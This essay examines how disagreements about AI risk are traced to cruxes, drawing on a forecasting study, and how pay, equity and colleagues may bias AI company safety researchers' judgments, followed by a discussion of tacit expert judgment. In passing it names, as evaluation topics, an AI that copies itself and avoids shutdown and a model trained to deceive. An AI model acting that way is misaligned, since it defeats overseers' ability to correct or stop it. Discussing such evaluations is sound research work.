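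Double crux spread mostly by word of mouth in circles close to CFAR, according to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, a LessWrong post. People who tried to practice it at local meetups often couldn't find anything to disagree about, because they had similar beliefs or dropped weak opinions as soon as anyone questioned them. When they did disagree, it was often over deep moral intuitions that no fact would settle. Strangers on the internet often disagree, but they don't trust each other enough to say what would change their minds. One commenter had twice used the method on a practical question and ended up debating how to add up different people's welfare, though both parties were utilitarians. Others replied that this counts as success, because the two had at least found out what they disagreed about.

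### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later tried a more demanding version of the search on AI risk itself, in an experiment that ran in April and May 2023 and is described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven skeptics were nine "superforecasters" (skilled generalist forecasters) and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

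The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum, and held calls in pairs, where they summarized each other's views before proposing cruxes. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff produced around 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of the ideas into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and then turned four into questions that took about an hour each.

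They scored the questions with the same arithmetic as for Ann and Ben. Each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used those two estimates and the participant's overall forecast to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. One score, the value of information, measures how much a person can expect the answer to change their forecast. Another, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer should change the gap between two people's forecasts. Both scores depend on how likely each answer is, so a shocking event that hardly anyone expects counts for little.

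The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5 percent. In comparison, settling B reduced Ann and Ben's disagreement by 81 percent.

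The two groups also barely changed their forecasts during the project. The median skeptic's forecast went from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, because each group could list the other's best arguments well in a survey at the end. The researchers allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

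The weak result has several innocent explanations. Events before 2030 may simply reveal little about 2100. The skeptics' forecasts were also so low that they could be expected to change very little. A person who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1 percent can't also think there is more than a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1 percent. The researchers also never asked about several cruxes coming true at once, so together the cruxes might explain much more than any one does alone.

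Other findings are harder to explain away. As the critic of double crux would have predicted, the two groups had largely different cruxes. The questions that mattered most to concerned participants were about alignment and alignment research, while skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Settling one group's questions would often not change the other group's views. The groups also had deeper disagreements that weren't specific to AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and thought of how large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

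The project did show more precisely where the groups disagreed. They came close to agreeing when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, with medians of 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned participants. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Sabien might count this as a partial success, since both sides now knew that much of their dispute was about timing. A funder choosing between alignment projects would have gained less, because neither group had given the other a reason to change its plans.

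The researchers wrote that their results raise the question of how much belief about AI risk comes from explicit arguments, how much from "difficult-to-articulate worldviews", and how much from motives unrelated to the truth. Readers discussed this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a shorter account of the study. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why the past is a poor guide, while a skeptic can point to the record. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't excuse the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He added that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, so they had more reason than the superforecasters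 to be biased.

The institute published its code and the participants' forecasts, with names replaced by aliases, as *adversarial-collab*, so anyone can redo the scoring. In a related project, the institute's researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to generate 75 questions whose answers might change people's minds about AI risk. They then scored the questions using forecasts from eight superforecasters. The interview questions that would resolve in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Searching for cruxes appears to produce better questions than choosing by popularity, although even the best questions settle little of the disagreement.

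Scholars who run experiments with their opponents have had similar experiences. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* belongs to a tradition of "adversarial collaboration", in which rivals agree in advance on what evidence should change each of their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants in such projects, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted and 24 percent that no one's had. About 41 percent gave more complicated answers, and some of them said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is close to the shared causal model that Sabien wants.

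### Stating cruxes in public

A grantmaker with a hundred applications can't spend two hours talking with every applicant, but he can ask them all to publish their cruxes. Readers with relevant data may then see that a crux is already false. Newcomers can learn what an established researcher's plan depends on without knowing anyone who could tell them. If a crux has a date on it, readers can check later whether the researcher kept to it.

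Readers learn more if the researcher includes numbers. Suppose an interpretability researcher publishes a crux about whether, by the end of 2028, her method will detect deception that colleagues have deliberately trained into a large model. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will. She gives her agenda a 0.6 chance of making advanced AI much safer if the method succeeds at this, and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. A reader can work out that she gives the agenda a 0.35 chance of success overall. If she tells donors that it will probably succeed, the reader can ask her to explain the discrepancy.

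A skeptic replies that he also gives her method a 0.5 probability of passing the test, but that a success would raise his confidence in the agenda only to 0.15, because a model deliberately trained to deceive may be nothing like one that learns to deceive by itself. He agrees with her that a failure would lower it to 0.1. His current confidence is therefore 0.125, which is 0.225 below hers. The gap would close if her method failed and double to 0.45 if it succeeded. A funder who had planned to wait for the experiment now knows that he needs to form his own opinion of what the test shows, because a success won't persuade the skeptic. The funder would have learned none of this if the two had written only that she was optimistic and the skeptic wasn't.

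None of this guarantees that a researcher's numbers reflect what she believes. She can name a crux that she doesn't really hold, perhaps without realizing it, and nobody will find out until the test result comes in and she doesn't change her mind. Setting the test far in the future delays that discovery, but an alignment researcher may have to do so if her real crux concerns systems that don't exist yet.

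An audience also changes what people are willing to say. Commenters on *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* kept asking for a public example of the method going well, and several explained why examples were hard to find. One pointed out that politicians and others who change their minds in public give their enemies evidence that they are often wrong. Another thought that most arguments worth having depend on claims that are hard to state precisely, that would provoke an outcry, that the speaker has no social right to make, or that the speaker can't back up with evidence. Two people who trust each other can make such claims in private, but in public they are likely to choose cruxes that sound respectable and that they can defend.

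The forecasting experiment found a crux that people might prefer not to publish. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought the most likely reason was a sensible one, that people whose reasoning you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But an applicant who told a grantmaker "I would drop this agenda if my friends did" would sound like a follower, even if the statement were true. The participants forecast under aliases, which may have made it easier for them to be frank, whereas a grant applicant has to give her name.

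Publishing the whole conversation can also disappoint readers, because the speakers' cruxes may not be theirs. Two commenters had watched the blogger Sarah Constantin hold a double crux in front of an audience. One noticed that neither speaker represented the commenter's own views, and that the speakers could have changed each other's minds without coming near the points the commenter cared about. The other learned more about the method from watching than from reading about it, and suspected that having an audience had made the discussion easier to follow. Both could be right, since a conversation can demonstrate the method well without covering a viewer's cruxes. Longer public exchanges, such as Yudkowsky's 2021 debate with the researcher Richard Ngo, have the same problem.

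Outsiders can also try to identify the premises behind a disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An analyst can see from a transcript which premises a speaker relied on, but has to guess which ones would change the speaker's mind if proved false.

*Musings on Double Crux* proposes that when a public argument turns sour, the two people continue in private until they at least agree about what they disagree about, and then publish a short statement that both have approved. This lets them talk frankly and still gives readers a result. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* argues for a more open version, in which people with opposed views of existential risk would work toward a joint belief in public. For a dispute between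 two alignment agendas, a private conversation followed by a joint statement seems more likely to reveal the real cruxes, though readers would have to trust that the statement omitted nothing important.

All of these arrangements are hard on people whose confidence comes from many small observations. The researcher who has watched small networks for three years may have no single belief that would change her mind if it proved false. If the critic of double crux is right, careful people's beliefs are often like this, and a grantmaker who mistakes it for stubbornness will turn away some of his best applicants. He could ask an easier question, such as which considerations matter most to her and roughly how much each would change her mind. CFAR's instructors allowed something similar, letting people say that they had eight reasons, any five of which would be enough.

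She might also look for a crux about her judgment instead of about networks. So far, other people have built on her hunches more often than on her other choices. She could record in advance which of her next experiments are based on hunches, and promise to stop relying on hunches if others build on five or fewer of the next 20, since five in 20 is the rate for her other choices. The grantmaker could hold her to that promise without either of them knowing where the hunches come from, but he would have to wait for 20 experiments and for other people to decide whether they were worth building on.

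## Motivated reasoning and conflicts of interest in AI company safety teams

A researcher who names a crux she doesn't hold may be fooling herself along with her readers. The worry is greatest for safety researchers at AI companies, who judge how dangerous their employer's products are and often own some of its shares. Suppose one of them writes a memo wrongly concluding that a new monitoring tool makes the next model safe enough to release. This could have happened in several ways.

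- She lied. She knew that the tool missed most attacks, and wrote the opposite.
- She made an error. She misread a column in a spreadsheet, and could as easily have misread it in the other direction.
- She engaged in motivated reasoning. She wanted the model to be safe, so she double-checked the bad test results and accepted the good ones at first glance. She believes every word of the memo.
- She rationalized. She had already agreed to the release because her whole team favored it, and then she looked for reasons to put in the memo.

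If a safety researcher misreads a column of data, a colleague who notices can correct the error in a minute, and she will probably thank him. If he finds that she dismissed a bad result, she will already have an explanation, possibly a good one.

Motivated reasoning and rationalization often occur together, but either can occur without the other. What someone wants to be true can bias how she reads the evidence long before she reaches a conclusion. People also rationalize conclusions they have no stake in, as when an expert with a sound hunch makes up a reason for it because somebody asked.

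### How people reach the conclusions they want

The standard account of how motivated reasoning works comes from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. In her view, people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They try to build a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. They build it by searching their memories for beliefs that support the conclusion, and they don't notice that the search is biased or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

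In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, psychologists led some subjects to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them to recall their own behavior. Subjects who had learned to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes, and recalled them earlier. When the psychologists repeated the manipulation on people chosen for being clearly introverted or extraverted, both groups shifted toward the desirable trait, but the extraverts always rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. Kunda concluded that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

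Motivated reasoning is easier when the question is vague. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits that they can interpret in their own favor, and this tendency shrinks when experimenters make them use a specific definition. "Safe enough to release" is also very open to interpretation, so a company researcher who has to define it before she sees any results has less freedom to reach the answer she wants. This is a good argument for part of the explicit-reasoning norm.

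Kunda's review also gives a reason to be careful about accusing a particular person of motivated reasoning. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people can reach self-serving conclusions from their prior beliefs alone. For example, a student who has always done well may sensibly blame one bad grade on bad luck. Kunda thought later experiments had answered these critics, but in those experiments researchers could give some people a motive and compare them with others who lacked it, which nobody can do with a company's staff. People who think an AI company does more good than harm are more likely to take a job there, so its employees would think better of it than outsiders do even if nobody's reasoning were biased.

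### Whether stated reasons expose bias

The argument that the norm exposes motivated reasoning has four premises:

1. People can keep a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable.
2. If they have to write the case down, other people can examine it.
3. A biased researcher's case will usually look worse than an unbiased researcher's.
4. Readers will notice the difference and trust the biased case less.

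Kunda's review supports the first premise. The second is true of whatever the researcher is free to publish, and the fourth depends on readers checking. The third is the weakest, because if people unconsciously build the case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, they have already removed the flaws that such an observer would notice.

Suppose the company researcher runs 12 tests of her monitoring tool, which passes seven and fails five. She reviews the five failures carefully, finds that three of those tests were badly designed, and drops those three. She doesn't review the seven passes, although four of those tests were badly designed too.

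| Tests she keeps | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| After checking only the failures | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| After checking everything | 3 | 2 | 60% |

Her memo reports that the tool passed seven of nine tests. An unbiased colleague would report three of five, a worse result from fewer tests. She can give a true and specific reason for each test she dropped, so her memo would look better to most readers than his. A reader would need to see the full list of 12 tests and ask whether she had checked the passes as carefully as the failures to catch the problem.

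*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in an experiment on 1,111 American adults. Some subjects read a table of results for a new skin cream. In a simplified version, 200 people who used the cream got better and 50 got worse, while 90 people who didn't use it got better and 10 got worse. Only 80 percent of the cream users got better, compared with 90 percent of the others, even though more cream users got better in total. The researchers chose numbers for which the two most common shortcuts give the wrong answer, and 59 percent of all subjects answered incorrectly.

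Other subjects saw the same numbers in a table labeled to show whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Among the tenth of subjects who were best with numbers, 75 percent read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57 percent read the handgun table correctly.

The researchers estimated that, among subjects who were good with numbers, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Their estimate for subjects who were bad with numbers was 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues think the skilled subjects accepted the quick, wrong answer when it suited them and did the harder calculation when it didn't. The company researcher did much the same with her 12 tests.

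A skilled subject who liked the right answer could have given excellent reasons for it, and a reader who saw only those reasons would have found nothing wrong with them. The researchers detected the bias by showing the opposite result to similar people, a comparison that a grantmaker or manager reading a single memo can't make.

The finding about skill is less secure than the finding about politics. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, plus or minus 16, and replications have had mixed results on whether being good with numbers makes the bias worse. The subjects were also members of the public answering one question about a divisive issue, with no penalty for a wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Still, the experiment doesn't support the hope that able people are immune, and in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*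 Kahan points to research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusion.

A promise made before the results come in protects against motivated reasoning better than an essay written afterward. The researcher who studies small networks made such a promise when she set her stopping rule. She could still talk herself into calling a failure a partial success, but she would have to justify that to a grantmaker who remembered the promise. Making the promise early may also reduce her own bias, since in some of the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

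### Why disclosure may not help

A company researcher could also tell readers about her conflict of interest and let them discount what she writes. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in a 2005 study. Their subjects guessed the value of the coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated more when the guessers knew about that incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little, so they ended up worse off than if they hadn't been told.

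The three researchers suggested that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed a conflict of interest, and may also exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. Cain and Loewenstein later ran experiments with Sunita Sah and found that some people follow advice they no longer trust because they don't want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. This pressure eased when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein also found that disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict, because many would rather have nothing to disclose.

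Someone reading a safety researcher's blog post is in a better position than the guessers, because she decides in private and can compare the post with what other people have written. But she has the same difficulty knowing how much to discount. If a researcher discloses that he owns shares in his employer, she can infer which way he might be biased but not by how much, so she doesn't know whether to cut his estimate of a monitor's reliability by 2 percent or by half.

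### What company researchers have at stake

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* discussed many of these incentives in November 2025. In it, he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work on the constitution, or behavior guide, for Anthropic's model Claude. The move prompted Wei Dai's post on hidden problems. Readers on two forums questioned Carlsmith about the move, and at least one Anthropic employee joined in.

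Pay is the most obvious incentive. A commenter reported that Anthropic was offering engineers and researchers in the middle of its pay scale about $550,000 a year. According to Transformer, the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A researcher who has taken on a mortgage that depends on a company salary may find it hard to conclude that she should leave.

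AI company employees receive much of their pay as equity. Carlsmith acknowledged that employees who hold equity will lose money when they choose safety over commercial success, and perhaps a lot if they decide the company should drop out of the race to build advanced AI.

Giving the shares away doesn't entirely remove the conflict. In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee said that the company matches relatively early employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings. If one of them donates $1 million in shares, charities receive $4 million. If the shares had first lost half their value, the charities would have received $2 million. An employee who cares more about those charities than about her own wealth therefore still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

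Access to models can also give researchers a reason to stay at a company, since those who resign may have to abandon the experiments they care about most. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems, though some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

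Several people in the LessWrong thread thought colleagues might influence researchers more than money does. A researcher whose friends all think the company is careful hears their reasons every day, and would disappoint them if she disagreed. Some of the experiments Kunda reviewed are consistent with this. People who expected to date one of three strangers liked that person better than the other two. In another, people liked a partner more if their own reward depended on the partner's performance.

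A researcher may also want to protect her opinion of herself. Someone who took the job to make AI safer would find it painful to conclude that she had spent three years making it more dangerous. Psychologists have found that people who freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences tend to revise their attitudes to fit what they did. The revisions are usually modest. Subjects who agreed to endorse a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but they still opposed it.

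Confidentiality can mislead readers even when it doesn't affect what the researcher believes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people avoid projects they don't expect the company to let them publish. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be face a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. If these accounts are accurate, every paper a company publishes could be sound while the collection is lopsided, like the memo that reported seven passes out of nine, and checking each paper for bad reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem.

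### What employees disclose, and what readers can check

Carlsmith's post largely meets the explicit-reasoning norm. He disclosed that he would receive equity, already held AI-related stocks, and had shown the post to communications staff at both organizations. Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there, but he could otherwise write freely if he spoke only for himself. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

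He was also open about some of his cruxes. He thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but said this was "not a decisive crux" for him because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wanted, and that he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake or that he could do more good elsewhere.

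Readers can check a few of these things. They can see whether he keeps publishing criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic. They can also see whether he signs a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. When a commenter asked why he hadn't signed it, he said he wanted to think more about its requirement of public support and might still sign.

They can't check his main reason for going, which was that this job might be the best way for him to help. He wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, but he didn't explain in the post what would make that the right decision, and readers on both forums asked him about this.

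Carlsmith's comments on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments about the safeguards its models need, show why such conditions matter. He thought earlier changes to the policy were plausibly reasonable, though he hadn't studied them closely, and he took them as a sign that voluntary policies have limits. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists him as working on Claude's constitution at Anthropic. But he had never said that a rewrite would make him leave, so readers can't tell from his staying whether he has kept to his stated reasons.

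One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to reach the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. Readers can't tell from the text which commenter is right, because either someone who had honestly weighed strong objections or someone who was explaining them away could have written it. If Carlsmith had left the objections out, his accuser and other readers would have had less to evaluate.

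Readers can ask which of an employee's claims his job gives him a reason to believe. Any new employee has a reason to believe that joining was a good idea, so readers should ask for more evidence on that point. Carlsmith's warnings about Anthropic seem to run against his employer's interest, so readers have more reason to take them as candid. The distinction isn't perfect, because such warnings may also help the employer. One LessWrong commenter noted that many people assume companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

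The Anthropic employee in the same thread disclosed similar interests. They hold equity, have made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and said its value had almost no effect on their decisions. As partial evidence, they said they never noticed thinking about it when arguing internally for steps that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Kunda's account supports this reply, since the people she describes don't realize their search for reasons is biased. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, and listed pressures they thought were stronger, including their social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know.

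Carlsmith decided to accept his equity but said he might give it up later. He wanted the money partly for donations and partly for his family, his security and his freedom to choose future work. He also wasn't sure that refusing equity would be a good general rule. If safety staff had to refuse it and other staff didn't, safety jobs would pay much less, and companies might lose strong researchers who care about both safety and money.

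*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In the same September 2026 statement, he said that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He gave no reasoning for the 10 percent, and nobody can score a single forecast of extinction. The claim about the plan is easier to test, because Anthropic could rebut it by publishing one. His position gives him the strongest motive to believe that Anthropic is trying its best, which is also the hardest of his claims to check from outside.

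### Employees who sign letters or resign

More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. To the extent that slower development would cost their employers money, the letter is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about motivated reasoning, in which employees believe whatever suits the company. If pay and colleagues reliably kept company researchers from reaching unwelcome conclusions, few of them would criticize the race they are part of.

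A signature on a shared letter is fairly weak evidence about any one person, though. Each signer takes less risk as one of 1,100 than they would alone, and keeps their job and equity. Readers also don't learn how individual signers reached their view or what would change it.

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He resigned in September 2026, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger was responding to this resignation. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that no equity vests before six. By his account, he therefore left with none, and he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

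Someone who gives up that much money probably means what he says. But sincerity doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. His case is also weak evidence about safety teams in particular, since he didn't work on one. And readers hear about the people who resign publicly, but not about colleagues with the same doubts who stay.

Some of Coxon's claims are easier to check than others. Anthropic could confirm or deny his dates of employment. According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he also claims in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private. An outsider would have to hear those private conversations to confirm this. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure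 to race would do in the future. That admission weakens his case against Anthropic, which makes the rest of his account more credible.

Coxon may also have a conflict of interest, since he still holds equity in OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though he criticized both companies. Resigning in public can also make it hard for a person to change their mind. After giving up a job and a lot of money, anyone would find it uncomfortable to decide that the danger was smaller than they had thought. The same pressure might keep a researcher at a company from deciding that she should never have joined.

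Coxon and Carlsmith disagree about whether to work at Anthropic, but they describe the case for racing similarly. Coxon thinks people at Anthropic understand the risks and go ahead because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might build it anyway. This argument serves AI companies' interests, but it may also be true. People inside a company can test it by asking what would show that a rival was willing to slow down, and whether they would then slow down too. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of his former colleagues may need more evidence to believe that a rival is showing restraint than to believe that it is being reckless.

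### Grantees and independent researchers

Researchers outside the companies have interests of their own, though they don't depend on a share price. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most nonprofits in the field turn to donors who are worried about advanced AI. A grantee who concluded that the danger was small, or that her approach to it didn't work, might have to find another career. The people involved are also close to one another. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano founded the organization that METR grew out of, now leads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources say people generally handle such ties in good faith.

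Academic researchers face some of the same incentives. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the attractions of interpretability once it had become popular: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

Independent critics may not need anyone's money, but they have reputations to protect. A writer who has predicted disaster for 20 years would lose standing if alignment turned out to be easy, just as a company's head of safety would if it turned out to be impossible. One participant in the LessWrong thread accepted that pessimists about AI also need a plan for dealing with their friends' influence, but thought it fair to hold company employees to a stricter standard because their product might destroy the world. The stricter standard seems right for people whose decisions affect a release, but less obviously right for essays and forecasts, where an outsider's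 mistake can mislead as many readers as an employee's.

These interests often favor different conclusions, so agreement between people who hold them is informative. Company researchers have a reason to think the danger is manageable, and grantees have a reason to think it is large and neglected. When Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, and Coxon, who had just left the company, agree that it isn't clearly on track to align superintelligence, neither salary nor resentment explains their agreement. It is still weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because many safety researchers inside and outside the companies read the same writers and trained in the same programs, and so may share a mistake unrelated to who pays them.

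Funders also have positions to protect. When Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he wanted to be explicit that he was leaving because he no longer had much to do with grantmaking. People who are unsure whether someone controls grants may be careful about criticizing him, and he will then hear fewer objections than he should.

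The grantmaker considering the proposal on small networks could be in the same position. If he pays for the first year and the results are mixed, refusing a second year would mean admitting that he chose badly. Like the researcher, he would have a reason to look for excuses for her failures and accept her successes without scrutiny. He could ask a colleague who had no part in the first grant to judge the renewal, and give that colleague the results of every experiment she ran, including the ones she dropped.

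## Tacit judgment and the limits of stated reasons

A researcher with nothing to gain from her conclusion can also give reasons that had little to do with how she reached it. In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), Jan Kulveit, who had objected to Pace's advice about sharing models, argues that much of an expert's judgment comes from processes the expert can't observe, and that people who demand reasons for it often get reasons the expert has just made up. He calls the essay a "gentle pushback" and accepts that society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, but he doubts that people who already value careful reasoning should aim to be much more transparent.

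### Kulveit's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Expert judgment comes partly from something like a trained black box. Experience shapes it, and it produces a feeling that an option is good or bad, but the expert can't see how.
2. The mind uses one process to reach conclusions and a different one to produce justifications.
3. An expert may therefore have come up with her stated argument after reaching her conclusion, in which case the argument isn't her crux.
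4. If it isn't her crux, she shouldn't change her mind much when somebody refutes it.

Kulveit compares the expert to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo combines a tree search, which explores what could follow each move, with a neural network that estimates how promising a position is. Someone who wanted to know why AlphaGo chose a move could read the sequences of positions it had searched, but nobody could trace the network's estimate back through the huge number of earlier games it depends on. Programmers could make AlphaGo display a few lines of play that happened to agree with the estimate. An observer might find these convincing but would understand only superficially why the move was good.

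A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Limits to Legibility* objected that a full search tree is also far too large to read. Someone replied that people can prune a tree to a readable size but can't do this with a network's arithmetic. Another commenter, a chess player, described how a program can show him that its move was better without explaining why. He plays the move he would have chosen instead, and the program beats him from there. He still has to work out what he was missing. He added that few arguments outside games can be settled so quickly.

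The fourth step assumes that the black box is reliable. Kulveit writes that a black box behind a weak argument often contains a "reality-tracking model", but his four steps are equally true of one that contains wishful thinking. The company researcher, for example, wanted her monitoring tool to work and dropped the tests it failed. Her stated reasons weren't her crux either, so refuting them might not have changed her mind, but in her case it should have.

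Kulveit predicts three harms from a strong norm of stating reasons. People will invent more arguments to cover for judgments they can't explain. They will judge worse, as a Go master would play worse if he made only moves he could justify to a beginner. And they will sometimes give up a sound judgment because someone refuted the poor argument they had invented for it. In some psychology experiments, people made worse intuitive judgments after giving reasons for them, but his own evidence is introspection and the comparison with Go. In a later review of his post, he blamed many of the rationalist community's coordination problems on people who replaced good intuitions with arguments, but he didn't describe any cases.

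On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called ofer defended pressing people to justify their decisions. The commenter wrote that if an unconscious desire for status or power is influencing someone's high-stakes decisions, others should push hard on that person's justifications, in the hope that the person and any onlookers will decide better. Kulveit and ofer don't really contradict each other, because they have different people in mind, but a grantmaker facing a confident applicant doesn't know which kind of person the applicant is.

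### Three versions of a conversation

Kulveit illustrates what he would like people to do instead with three versions of one conversation. In each, someone asks a friend why he thinks it would be a bad idea to get a certain person to adopt Getting Things Done, a system for organizing tasks.

In the first version, the friend says that he doesn't know exactly, but feels it won't do the person any good.

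In the second conversation, the friend tries to be legible by citing two Twitter threads, one saying that research on similar techniques doesn't replicate and another about research linking over-organized lives to less creativity. The questioner says those studies are weak, and the friend gives in. Kulveit thinks this conversation is worse than the first. The friend's opinion never depended on the studies, so he discarded what he knew about the person because of a flaw in something he read on Twitter.

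In the third, the friend says that he can't explain his view transparently. Based on his sense of this person, he thinks there is a fairly high risk that the system won't help. He thinks this sense comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and similar feelings he had in the past were right more than half the time.

The third answer is to describe the experience that trained the intuition and how often it has been right. The researcher who studies small networks did this when she told her grantmaker that other people had built on 12 of her 20 hunches.

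"More than half the time" may mean very little, though. Suppose the friend predicted failure for 20 people and was right about 12. If 60 percent of the people who try the system get nothing out of it, he would have done as well by choosing 20 people at random. The questioner needs to know how often the system fails in general and whether the friend wrote his predictions down, since people remember their successes. He also needs to know whether anyone ignored the friend's warnings. If everyone the friend warned stayed away from the system, the friend never learned whether it would have helped them. The researcher's record is more useful than the friend's because she compared her hunches with her other choices.

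One reader of the LessWrong copy thought the friend had given up too early. The friend could have imagined the person using the system and described what he saw. Perhaps the person becomes more anxious, or uses it for two weeks and then stops, or works so hard that he burns out. The friend still couldn't say why he expected that outcome, but he would have made a prediction that someone could check and that another person with a different intuition could dispute.

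Another reader worried about people who switch defenses. They answer criticism of their unclear reasoning by appealing to intuition and their track record, and answer criticism of their track record by saying that past mistakes don't make them wrong now and that critics must engage with their argument. Kulveit's third version is open to this abuse. A grantmaker could prevent it by asking applicants to say beforehand whether to judge a proposal by its argument or by their record, and holding them to the answer.

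### Three reasons for not saying

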